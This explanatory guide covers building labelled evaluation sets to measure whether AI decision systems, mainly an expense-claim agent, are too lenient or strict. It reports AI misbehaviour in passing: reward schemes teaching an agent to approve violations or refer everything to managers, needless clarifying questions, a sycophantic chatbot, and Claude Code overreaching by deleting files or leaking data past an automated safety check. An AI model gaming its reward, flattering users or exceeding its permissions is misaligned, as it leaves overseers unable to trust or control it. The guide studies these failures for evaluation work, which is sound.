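Training made these systems more likely to do whatever had scored well, though none of them had a goal of being lenient or strict. A developer can therefore often predict whether a system will be too lenient or too strict by working out what score each answer would get.

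Suppose an expense agent gets 1 point when a manager accepts its decision and loses points when the manager overrides it. It scores 0 if it refers the claim to the manager without a recommendation. The agent should refuse dinners slightly over the limit, but managers approve 70% of them. The table shows the agent's average score on these dinners for two penalty sizes.

| Agent's answer | Override costs 1 point | Override costs 3 points |
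|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Refuse | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Refer to the manager | 0 | 0 |

The agent learns to approve these dinners when the penalty is smaller and to refer them all when it is larger, much as Composer learned to ask questions. In both cases, the managers are equally lenient and the correct answer gets the lowest reward. Referral also sends the final decision back to those managers.

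The scores depend on who gives the feedback. If employees rated the agent and disliked every refusal, approving a claim would always score highest, regardless of the policy. The person who labelled their own email wanted spam blocked, so the filter got good labels for blocking it correctly and became very good at doing so.

A developer can make this calculation before training, using a sample of cases that independent reviewers say the system should refuse and a record of how users responded to each possible answer. If refusing those cases scores lower on average than approving them, more feedback of the same kind will teach the system to approve them.

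## Deciding what counts as the correct decision

Reviewers can't say which claims a system should refuse until someone tells them what makes a refusal correct. Suppose Maya invites two clients to dinner and orders three set meals at $60 each, under a limit of $75 a person. One client cancels an hour beforehand, and the restaurant charges for all three meals. The $180 bill comes to $60 each for the three people expected, which is within the limit, but $90 each for the two who ate, which is over it.

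### Four standards

A developer could judge this claim by the written rule, what the rule's owner intended, what happens afterwards, or what the user prefers.

Under the written rule, Tom should refuse the claim, because two diners may spend only $150. Even this rule needs interpretation, since Maya could argue that "a head" means a person she ordered for. The written rule suits limits that anyone can check and that the company wants to apply without argument. Ramp lets customers enforce some of these, such as dollar limits and blocked-vendor lists, with fixed rules instead of the LLM.

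Priya, the finance director who wrote the limit, may say she wanted to keep staff out of expensive restaurants. By that intention, Tom should approve the claim, because a $60 menu isn't extravagant. If she wanted every client dinner to have a predictable cost, he should refuse it. An owner's intention is a good standard for policies that use words such as "reasonable", as long as the owner is available to explain them. Priya may be lenient too if she likes Maya, so the developer should remove the names before asking her.

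Later outcomes can serve as ground truth for loans and fraud checks, where an event eventually shows whether the decision was right. No such event will show whether the company should have paid for the third meal at Maya's dinner, even if the client signs a contract next month. An outcome can also be a poor measure of what the developer cares about. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its makers trained it on rearrests, which are a biased record of who reoffended.

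If the user's preference is the standard, the right answer is whatever Tom wants, and he wants to approve.

| Standard | What makes a label correct | Suitable for | Maya's dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | It follows the policy's words | Fixed limits and bans | Refuse |
| Owner's intention | It serves the purpose of the policy | Policies that need judgement | Approve, if Priya only wanted to prevent extravagance |
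| Later outcome | Events show it was right | Loans, fraud, fault diagnosis | No answer |
| User's preference | The user wants it | Code completion, search | Approve |

Priya and Tom agree here, but a small change in the facts could make them disagree. If Maya had known about the cancellation for two days and forgotten to tell the restaurant, Priya might refuse to pay for the third meal, while Tom might still approve it to avoid an awkward conversation.

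If the developer doesn't choose a standard, the labellers will probably mix several. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people to judge whether someone had broken a rule. One rule banned dogs from a restaurant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A blind man's well-behaved guide dog violates the wording of this rule but not its purpose, and a squawking parrot does the reverse. Both the wording and the purpose affected people's answers.

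How much weight people give to a rule's words and its purpose can depend on how long they have to think. Nunes and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which some people had to answer within four seconds and others had to wait at least 15. The rule's words had a stronger effect on the people who waited (0.66, compared with 0.48), and its purpose had a weaker one (0.24, compared with 0.39). So when a careful reviewer refuses a claim that Tom approved in two seconds, they may disagree partly because the reviewer thought for longer, and Tom need not have been lazy or kind. But the people who waited also had to justify their answers in writing, which may have made them more literal.

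A developer can't avoid the choice by asking an LLM to draft the labels, because the models in the same research also responded to both a rule's words and its purpose. They may still be less swayed than people by sympathy for the person involved, which is different from attention to a rule's purpose. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. A sympathetic defendant slightly influenced the judges, while the model followed the law, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

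Posner and Saran think this may be a weakness, even if it sounds like an advantage to anyone who wants labels free of kindness. In a passage quoted by Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, they argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. A company that wants its managers to do the same should say so before anyone labels a claim. Otherwise, the golden dataset will record every such departure as an error.

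### When the user's action is the right standard

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. The action the programmer actually takes is almost by definition the right answer, because the model's task is to predict it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trained the model on whether users accepted its suggestions.

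In the post's simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and scores 0 if it shows nothing. As with the edits and questions of Cursor's Composer agent, these scores set a cut-off, and the model learns to show nothing when the chance that the user will accept is below 25%. Showing nothing does less harm than Composer's needless questions did, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just carries on typing.

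Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both percentages are relative to the old model and people used the two equally, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) with a fifth fewer interruptions. The number of accepted suggestions would probably have fallen if the new model had raised its acceptance rate by showing only the easiest ones. These are Cursor's own figures, and its post doesn't include the number of accepted suggestions that contained bugs.

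Google applies a similar standard to software that warns programmers about possible mistakes in their code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning on which developers take no positive action. This includes correct warnings that nobody understands, but not mistaken ones that lead someone to tidy up their code. Checks that appear during code review must keep effective false positives below 10%. Developers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. If a tool gets too many "Not useful" clicks relative to "Please fix" clicks, Google switches it off until its author improves it.

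This standard makes sense because the warnings are meant to help developers improve code, and a warning that everyone ignores doesn't do that. During one week in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from a tool called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings identified real bugs, but a significant fraction of those bugs weren't important enough to fix. Labelling each warning only as true or false would not have shown which bugs were worth fixing.

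Developers' reactions are much less reliable as evidence that a warning is correct. One of Google's checks flagged code that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer complained that the check was wrong, but according to Sadowski and colleagues, it was right every time and the developers had misunderstood the function. The team rewrote the warning to explain the function's limits, and the complaints stopped. If the team had treated the complaints as correct labels, it might have removed a check that worked.

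A low rate of fixes is ambiguous in the same way. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* describes the share of warnings that lead to a code change as a common measure in industry, where ground truth is lacking. If developers often ignore a rule's warnings, the rule may produce false alarms or give advice they can't act on.

#### Searchers who check the labellers

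Microsoft checks outside labellers' judgements against those of its users. Search engine developers need to know which results are relevant, and companies often pay labellers to judge this. The labellers have to guess what the searcher wanted. If someone types a company's name to get to its website, a labeller who doesn't realise this may give the website no special credit, and collecting more labels from people with the same misunderstanding won't correct the error.

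*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses labels from the people who did the searches, and counts anyone else's label as an error if it differs. Bing had about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher had rated one above the other, from about fifty countries and in about ten languages. Measured against these pairs, the best crowd workers were 19% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate, at a twentieth of the cost. Microsoft had chosen the GPT-4 prompt because it performed well, which may explain part of GPT-4's lead over the employees.

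Microsoft calls the searchers' ratings "gold" labels, although they come from users rather than independent reviewers. Searchers deliberately rated results as good, neutral or bad, at or near the time of the search, and Microsoft staff sometimes checked the ratings. A developer who wants to use people's preferences as the standard can ask for them this way instead of inferring them from clicks.

### Whose interest the decision protects

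User actions work well as ground truth in these products because the person deciding is usually the person the decision should help. A programmer who accepts a useless suggestion has to delete it, and a searcher who misjudges a page wastes their own time. An expense policy, however, limits how people spend the company's money. If Tom's approval were correct just because he gave it, the policy couldn't restrain him.

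A developer can therefore ask who loses if the user decides badly. In the case of Maya's dinner, the company loses. A medication alert protects the patient, so we can't judge whether it was useful by whether the doctor wanted to dismiss it. The answer can also vary within one product. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with a security flaw, the people who use the finished software may suffer most.

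Google's book chapter on code-checking tools explains that developers can ignore warnings during code review, so the company also has checks that block a change until it passes. Google reserves blocks in its compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, for correctness errors that it can detect without effective false positives, so it doesn't need to rely on developers' opinions of those errors.

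Sometimes the company has left the decision to the user. If Priya gives Tom a yearly sum for client dinners and tells him to spend it as he thinks best, his preference becomes a reasonable standard and the $75 limit is only advice. The developer should confirm this with Priya, because Tom's habit of approving dinners above the limit doesn't show that anyone authorised him to.

Users can also misjudge their own interests. ChatGPT users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o liked it, even though it sometimes encouraged them to act impulsively. A user's immediate reaction is a better label for a line of code, which the user can read and test, than for advice whose effects may take months to appear.

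### Asking about facts or about the rule

A developer who wants to label expense claims by the written policy can give reviewers a checklist to record whether the receipt is missing, whether the meal was excessive and whether the guests were clients. A program then marks the claim as a violation if any answer breaks the policy. This may produce stricter labels than asking reviewers whether they would refuse the claim, even though it looks more objective.

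Balagopalan and colleagues compared these two ways of asking. They wrote four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on an internet forum. Each code banned any item with at least one of three features. The dog code, for example, banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive. They collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each code and recruited 3,373 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

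One group identified the features present in each item without seeing the code, and the researchers used their answers to work out whether the item broke the code. Another group read the code, said whether each item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group assessed every item.

In all four settings, people who only identified features implied more violations than people who had read the code reported, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap in the share of people reporting a violation was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people who had read the code were also less likely to say the feature was present. Many meals were hard to classify, and the two groups gave significantly different answers on 63% of those.

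The difference may have arisen because the people looking for features didn't know what their answers were for. A dog can seem large in general but not too large for an apartment. To test this, the researchers told a third group about the setting without showing them the code, and a significant difference remained. In a smaller check, asking for the reasons before the judgement had no significant effect.

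The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that people gave the benefit of the doubt when judging violations because a wrong accusation could do more harm than a wrong description of a dog. The participants were judging strangers' clothes and dogs, so they had no reason to be lenient to please a colleague or avoid a complaint. If the explanation is right, some of Tom's leniency may be ordinary caution about accusing people, which an independent reviewer would share.

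Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label and tested them on direct judgements of violation. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as it would if 20% to 40% of the training labels were wrong, or if at least half of the training data were discarded.

The comparison counts the direct judgements as correct because the researchers want systems that reproduce human judgement. A landlord who wants no large dogs might prefer the harsher labels. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments* concludes that factual data will produce systems that apply norms more harshly than people do. But the researchers used four fictional codes and deliberately picked items that might plausibly have a banned feature, which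 is not enough to show that this will happen with every policy.

#### What this means for a golden dataset

The features in the study were mostly vague, such as "large" or "high sugar content". Expense policies contain some vague terms too, and reviewers who tick "excessive" on a checklist may be harsher than those asked whether Maya broke the policy. The effect should be much smaller for a dollar limit, because a $180 bill for two people comes to $90 each however the developer words the question.

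Harsher labels would make managers look more lenient. Suppose reviewers label 100 dinner claims with vague details. They mark 30 as violations when they use the checklist, but only 20 of those 30 when they answer the direct question. Managers refuse 10 of those 20 and approve everything else. They have then wrongly approved 20 of 30 claims (67%) by the checklist and 10 of 20 (50%) by the direct question. The managers are lenient by either measure, but a developer using the checklist would overestimate how much correction the system needs.

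It is therefore safer to show reviewers the policy, ask whether the company should refuse the claim under it, and then ask for the reason. The developer can still use a checklist for facts such as the date and the amount. If the developer combines checklist answers into a final label, comparing a sample of those labels with direct judgements would show how much harsher the labels are.

### Writing exceptions into the policy

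A supporter of literal labels could reply that a company shouldn't need to rely on the benefit of the doubt. If Priya is happy to pay for guests who cancel late, she can add to the policy that a guest who cancels within 24 hours still counts towards the limit. Maya's limit would then be $225 for three people, and her $180 dinner would be within the written rule.

This is a strong reply for exceptions that come up often. Everyone can read the new sentence, so employees get the same treatment whether their managers are strict or kind. Reviewers and software can both apply it without guessing what Priya meant. The company also only has to fix a disagreement between the written rule and the owner's intention once.

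The approach works less well for rare cases. Priya can't foresee every reason for an expensive dinner, and each new exception creates new hard cases, such as a client who cancels 26 hours ahead or a guest Maya invents and then says cancelled. Vague words also stay vague, no matter how many examples follow them. Balagopalan and colleagues go further, arguing that judging whether someone broke a rule is a single process that doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying logic to them.

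As a practical compromise, reviewers can record cases where the written rule and the owner's intention seem to give different answers. If the same difference recurs, Priya can change the policy and the developer can relabel the affected claims. For the odd case that the written policy doesn't cover, the golden label should follow whichever standard the company chose at the start. Any exceptions should come from Priya rather than from Tom's past approvals.

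### What labellers should see

After choosing a standard, a team still has to decide which facts the labellers may use. Ramp's staff labelled claims using only information in the company's system, even though a manager might have known more. There is a good reason for this restriction, although it seems unfair to the manager.

Suppose managers approve 20 dinners that appear to exceed the limit. In 8 cases, the manager knows about an extra guest whom the claim doesn't mention, and the dinner is within policy. In the other 12, there was no extra guest. If labellers phone the managers and find this out, they will label 8 dinners "approve" and 12 "refuse", but the software can't get both groups right because all 20 look the same to it. When the developer tests prompts, every refusal of one of the 8 counts as a mistake. This pushes the developer to loosen the prompt, but a looser prompt would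 approve the other 12 too.

Labels that use only the visible facts avoid this problem, because the system could in principle match every one of them. But under these labels, the managers appear to have made 20 false approvals when they made 12. To measure the managers' leniency, someone has to record a second answer that accounts for what the managers knew.

If the two answers often differ, the company has another reason to make employees list their guests.

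Labellers should also see each claim as it stood when the system had to decide. If Maya repaid the extra $30 a week later, the repayment shouldn't affect the label, because that information wasn't available at the time.

### The "needs review" label

Sometimes the visible facts don't support either "approve" or "refuse" as a fair label. Ramp's agent can answer "needs review", and Ramp's engineers say being unsure is sometimes the ideal result. A golden dataset can also include "needs review" as a correct answer, so that a system gets credit for asking a person when it should.

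The right label for Maya's dinner then depends on what the record contains. Suppose Priya has said that the company pays for late cancellations, and the developer is labelling by what she intended.

| What the record shows | Golden label |
|---|---|
| Two diners and a $180 bill, with no sign of a third meal | Refuse |
| Two diners, but three set menus on the receipt and no explanation | Needs review |
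| Three set menus and a message from the client cancelling that evening | Approve |

In the middle case, the receipt raises a question that Maya can easily answer. In the first case, a guest may have cancelled, but nothing in the record suggests it. Some unknown fact could excuse almost any violation, so if labellers chose "needs review" whenever they could imagine such a fact, they would hardly ever refuse a claim. A system could then score well by referring every difficult claim for review.

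Ramp defines "needs review" as an edge case in which the model is unsure. A golden dataset needs a narrower definition, because labellers can be unsure for two reasons. They may be missing a fact, such as how many people Maya ordered for, in which case "needs review" is the right label. Or they may know everything about the dinner but not whether the policy covers cancelled guests. Priya should settle that question, and the label should then become "approve" or "refuse". If it stays at "needs review", the system will keep sending managers a policy question that each may answer differently.

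Labellers who choose "needs review" should therefore write down what question needs answering and who could answer it. Ramp's agent already has to explain why it is unsure, so the developer can compare its explanation with the labeller's question. If the agent sends Maya's dinner for review because the restaurant's name is hard to read, it has given the right answer for the wrong reason, and it may miss a third meal on the next receipt.

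## Choosing the cases and labelling them

Priya can settle whether Maya's dinner was within policy, but a golden dataset needs a few hundred claims, and somebody has to choose them. The choice matters as much as the labels, because a developer can't learn how a system handles dinners from a thousand correctly labelled train fares.

### Where the cases come from

The natural starting point is a random sample of past claims. It has roughly the same mix of claims as the log, so it can reveal kinds of mistake that nobody thought to look for. However, most of the claims in it will be easy. If 10% of claims break the policy, as in the earlier examples, a sample of 200 contains only about 20 that the system should refuse.

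The developer can get more hard cases by sampling them at a higher rate. Suppose the log holds 9,000 routine claims and 1,000 borderline ones, where the bill is within $20 per person of the limit. The developer samples 200 of each, and reviewers label them.

| | Routine | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the log | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims in the sample | 200 | 200 |
| Claims in the sample that break the policy | 4 | 100 |
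| Of those, claims the system approves | 3 | 30 |

Adding the columns gives 33 false approvals out of 104, or 32%. That is too low for the company as a whole because the sample has far too many borderline claims. Each routine claim in the sample stands for 45 in the log (9,000/200), and each borderline claim stands for 5. The system would therefore wrongly approve about 3 × 45 + 30 × 5 = 285 claims out of 4 × 45 + 100 × 5 = 680, or 42%.

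The weighted estimate is correct on average but imprecise, because it depends heavily on only four routine claims. If the system had approved one of those four instead of three, the estimate would have been 29%. It's safer to also report the two groups separately, and to label more routine claims if the overall rate matters.

Before anyone labels the claims, the developer has to group them by something already visible, such as the amount or a missing receipt, or by a rough first label from a model. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), a review of tests for AI agents, used an LLM to sort research papers, then picked 54 for people to check so that every category had at least two. Two cases are enough to show whether people understand a category, but far too few to estimate its error rate.

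Disagreement between models is another way to find hard cases. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several LLMs label the same statements, and experts then focus on the contested ones. A developer could do this with two or three candidate prompts for the expense agent. But if all the prompts make the same mistake on a case, the experts won't see it.

#### Errors that users report

Ramp's engineers turn the errors that users flag into candidate test cases, which are valuable because the errors really happened and somebody cared about them. But a dataset made only from complaints leaves out every error that nobody noticed or reported, and those errors are mostly of one kind.

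*Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement* (Lynam, 2009) describes an email user, called X, who received 49,086 messages over eight months. X's spam filter sorted them, and X regularly looked through both the wanted mail and the spam and reported the filter's mistakes. Lynam later ran several other filters over the same mail and had X recheck the messages where any of them disagreed with the recorded label. This changed 429 labels, 421 from wanted mail to spam and 8 from spam to wanted mail.

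Of the errors that X failed to report, 98% were false approvals, meaning spam that reached the inbox. X left them unreported because a stray piece of spam isn't worth much trouble, not out of kindness to anyone or fear of a complaint.

#### Invented cases

Some rules come up so rarely that the log has no examples. If the company banned gift cards last week, the developer will have to invent a few gift card claims. Whoever writes an invented case already knows the intended answer, which saves work. But people tend to write obvious violations, just as the fake bombs at airports were sometimes too easy to spot. Invented cases also don't represent any particular number of real claims, so they have no weight and don't belong in an estimate of the overall rate.

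### Anthropic's three test sets

Anthropic tested Claude Code's automated check on three sets of cases from different sources and published the results in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The planted commands described earlier come from a later study. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published rates by a method explained below.

| Test set | Origin | Mistake it measures | Rate | 95% interval |
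|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Employees' real use of Claude Code | Blocking a harmless action | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 overreaching actions | Real sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later | Allowing a dangerous action | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 attempts to leak data | Generated for the test | Allowing a dangerous action | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

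If Anthropic had tested only the generated cases, it could have reported that the check missed about one dangerous action in 18. On the real ones it missed about one in six, or 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number". Realism may explain only part of the gap, because the two sets also differ in subject. The generated cases are all attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go, while the real ones include things like deleting files that Claude wrongly assumed it could delete.

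The real cases are better evidence, but there are only 52 of them, and they aren't a random sample of overreaching actions. An action that an employee approved and nobody questioned afterwards could not enter the set. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had flagged the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which doesn't mention overwriting the shared history. A busy employee could easily make the same mistake and click "approve". If so, the set has too few of the cases that the check is most likely to miss, and the true miss rate is above 17%.

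Anthropic also used these 52 cases to adjust the check's first stage and to decide how much of each session the check should read. A system usually does somewhat better on cases its developers have used this way than on new ones.

Anthropic describes the 10,000 ordinary actions as real actions from its employees and doesn't say that anyone independently labelled them as harmless. If nobody did, some of the 40 or so actions that the check blocked may have been dangerous. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 were dangerous and the check caught 8. It would then have wrongly blocked 32 harmless actions, a rate of 0.32% instead of 0.4%. That error is small, and it makes the check look worse than it is. When nearly all unlabelled cases are harmless, treating them all as harmless is a reasonable shortcut for measuring needless blocks, but it would be useless for measuring missed dangers because it assumes that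 there aren't any.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the expense agent approves 3 of the 20 claims that it should refuse. Its error rate is 15% on this sample, but a different 20 claims might have produced one mistake or six. A *95% confidence interval* is a range of true error rates that are reasonably consistent with the result.

The Wilson interval, a standard choice for shares like this one, contains every true rate under which the result would not be very surprising. If the true rate were 36%, the agent would approve about seven of the 20 on average, and three would be near the bottom of what chance usually produces. If the true rate were 5%, it would approve one on average, and three would be near the top. The interval therefore runs from about 5% to 36%, so the agent might be fairly strict or might approve a third of everything it should refuse.

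With 30 false approvals out of 200, the observed rate is again 15%, but with ten times as many cases the interval is about a third as wide, from 11% to 21%.

A simpler method puts the same margin on either side of 15%. For 3 out of 20, this gives a range from −1% to 31%. An error rate can't be negative, so this method is best avoided when the counts are small. It also fails when there are no errors, because the margin is then zero. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 20 runs up to 16%, so a perfect score on 20 claims is weak evidence that an agent is strict.

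The "95%" means that if a developer drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Only the claims that the agent should refuse count towards these totals, so a dataset of 1,000 random claims with 100 violations gives an interval based on 100 cases. At that rate, reviewers would have to label about 2,000 random claims to get 200 violations. They would need only about 400 from the borderline group above, where half the claims break the policy. If two people each spend three minutes labelling every claim, that is 40 hours of work instead of 200.

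An interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for wrong labels or for a sample that leaves out the errors nobody reported. It also assumes that the cases are independent. Twenty dinners that the same salesperson claimed at the same restaurant are closer to one case than to 20, because an agent that gets one wrong will probably get them all wrong.

For a first version, a developer might reasonably label 200 random claims and 200 borderline ones, then add a few dozen reported errors and invented cases in a separate list. The random claims represent ordinary traffic. The borderline claims are where leniency is most likely, and 200 of them give a usable estimate of it. The separate list is for checking that particular mistakes don't come back.

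### Writing the guide and labelling the claims

The labellers need a written guide before they start. It should state the standard the company chose, quote the rules, and work through borderline examples. Lynam and his colleague Gordon Cormack did this for spam, which they defined roughly as unwanted bulk email from a sender with no current relationship to the recipient. Their examples explain the definition better than its wording does. An annoying chain letter from a friend isn't spam, because the friend knows you. A bank's advertisement for a new fund isn't spam either, if you have an account there. But if an e-card company you once used emails you to sell prescription drugs, that is spam, because the relationship is over and had nothing to do with drugs.

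For expense claims, the guide could include Maya's dinner with the cancelled guest, a dinner $2 over the limit, and a receipt too blurry to read. Each example should have an answer and a reason.

The developer then tries the guide on a small batch of cases. In the study of kidney-drug alerts described earlier, for example, Cho and colleagues revised their criteria until reviewers agreed on more than 90% of 50 random cases. It makes sense to label the rest only after this trial, because any change to the guide may alter labels already given.

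Two people label each claim independently. They see the claim as it stood when the system had to decide, but not what the manager did, what the system recommended or what the other labeller said. If the developer picked some claims for a particular reason, the labellers shouldn't know that either, because a labeller who is told that a claim is a suspected violation will probably be more inclined to label it as one. The experts in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* saw all the contested statements in one shuffled set, with no sign of which category had led to each one's selection.

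Each labeller also writes a short reason for every answer. If only refusals needed a reason, approving would be less work, and the labellers would have the same incentive as Tom. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this kind of extra work on 2,784 people, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more of the real errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed (it was between 66% and 68% in both groups). A similar shift towards approval would be especially harmful in a dataset built to measure leniency.

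When the two labellers disagree, the claim goes to Priya, who owns the rule, because a third labeller would only add another guess about what she meant by it. She reads both labellers' reasons without their names, decides on the label, and writes down why. If her reason would apply to other claims, the developer adds it to the guide and looks for earlier labels that it changes.

She should also see a random handful of the claims on which the labellers agreed, in case they made the same mistake.

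It helps to give Priya similar claims together. Lynam found that people judging spam were faster, and probably more accurate, when they sorted the messages by sender and judged a whole newsletter at once. If Priya sees all the late cancellations in one sitting, she is less likely to approve one in March and refuse an identical one in May. But the initial labellers should get the claims in random order, because a labeller who sees similar claims in a row could repeat one hasty answer for all of them.

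### Labellers who see an AI's answer first

An LLM could draft the labels so that people only have to correct them, as OpenAI's guide to its imaginary receipt-checking system recommends. This seems like a sensible use of experts' time, but people who see a plausible answer tend to keep it.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much seeing a model's suggestions changes the labels people choose. They recruited 410 people online to label quotes from recorded community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination during the Covid pandemic. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes, choosing one or more of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some groups worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and could accept or ignore them. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

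People who worked alone chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. People who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the increase.

The researchers then used the finished labels to grade GPT-4, as a developer would. Their measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its text suggestions, even though its answers were identical in both cases. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, gained about as much when people saw its suggestions, going from 0.44 to 0.79.

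GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about the conversations. People who saw the suggestions found 19 quotes in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, while people working alone found 4.

GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time, either. Labelling took an average of 54 seconds per quote without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although people who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were. The people who saw suggestions felt more confident in their work.

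GPT-4 may have been right about some of these labels. The people who worked alone often disagreed with each other, so their majority vote is a doubtful standard, and accepting a good suggestion isn't a mistake. The experiment shows a danger either way, because labels that move towards whichever model drafted them can't be used to find out how good that model is. The labellers were also crowdworkers doing a task with few clear answers, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that experts might be less easily swayed. Labellers checking a dollar limit also have less room to be persuaded than labellers judging "mistrust or skepticism".

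Clear rules don't remove the problem, however. Beck and colleagues asked people to check figures that each had one correct answer under written definitions. People caught 82% of the supposed AI's wrong digits and about 77% of the figures it had copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that were in the table but didn't meet the definitions. Every group saw suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes people would have made without them. Still, an expert correcting a model's draft labels would probably fix a misread total but could easily leave a misapplied rule in place, including one applied too leniently.

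Labellers can use the model without this problem if they see its answer only after recording their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) followed this order when labelling what short texts reveal about their speakers, and the model's answers drew attention to things people had overlooked. In one text, an Italian complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian, people had missed the clue that the speaker was vegetarian. For expense claims, the developer can keep both labellers' first answers, compare them with the model's, and send Priya any claim where the model's answer differs from both. Keeping the first answers also lets the developer check how far the model has changed the final labels.

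### Measuring agreement

Suppose two labellers have each judged the same 100 claims.

| | Second labeller approves | Second labeller refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First labeller approves** | 80 | 6 |
| **First labeller refuses** | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 88 claims, but chance alone would produce about 76% agreement. Each of them approves 86% of claims. Two people who approved that share at random would both approve 0.86 × 0.86, or about 74%, and both refuse 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2%.

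*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room the labellers have filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The low figure reflects a real disagreement about which claims to refuse, which is what the dataset is meant to establish. Of the 20 claims that at least one labeller refused, both refused only 8. They agree about which claims to approve.

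Kappa depends on the mix of claims as well as on the labellers. If both labellers had approved the same 46 claims, refused the same 42 and still disagreed on 12, they would still agree 88% of the time, but kappa would be 0.76. A developer who adds borderline claims to the sample may therefore see kappa rise or fall even if the labellers work just as carefully. Rules of thumb such as "0.6 is acceptable" ignore this, so it's better to print the whole table next to kappa.

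#### What low agreement can mean

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Their paper, *Data Annotation as Measurement*, identifies five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the labeller. These can look the same in the final labels but need different remedies. A developer with a kappa of 0.50 should therefore read the disagreements before choosing a remedy.

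One labeller may have been careless. That person will give thin reasons or cite things that aren't on the receipt, and will often give a different answer when shown the same claim again. The developer can retrain or replace that labeller.

If the rule is unclear, the disagreements will cluster around particular kinds of case, such as dinners with cancelled guests, and the labellers' reasons will show that two careful people read the same sentence differently. Replacing the labellers would not fix this. Priya has to choose one reading and add it to the guide.

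*BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning in LLMs, shows how much this can help. Two people labelled three kinds of behaviour in the models' written reasoning. Their kappa was 0.80 for one kind, 0.25 for another and 0.00 for the third. The 0.80 suggests that they weren't simply careless. After a round of refinement, their kappa was 1.00 for all three.

The claim may also be contestable. Both labellers know the rule and the facts, but they still disagree about whether a $90 bottle of wine for an important client is "reasonable". A longer guide won't settle every case like this. Priya can decide, but the developer should mark the claim as contested and keep both original labels, because a system that agrees with the labeller she overruled hasn't made the same kind of mistake as one that approves a forged receipt.

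Missing facts can split labellers too, and those claims usually belong under "needs review".

High agreement can also be misleading. Harvey and colleagues warn that labellers can agree with each other while misunderstanding the task in the same way, and *JABER* (2026), which proposes a method of quality control for labels, makes the same point about people and LLMs that share a bias. Suppose both labellers used to manage sales teams and think that a $95 dinner is normal. Their kappa could be 0.9, and the dataset would be as lenient as the log it was supposed to replace. Suggestions from a model also raise agreement. In the experiment with the community conversations, all five people chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and 38% when the screen highlighted those labels. A developer who looked only at agreement would have thought that the highlighting had improved the labelling.

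The developer can partly fix this by recruiting labellers from different departments. Two such labellers will agree less often than two from the sales team, but their agreement will be stronger evidence that the label is correct.

### The spam corpus that filters helped to label

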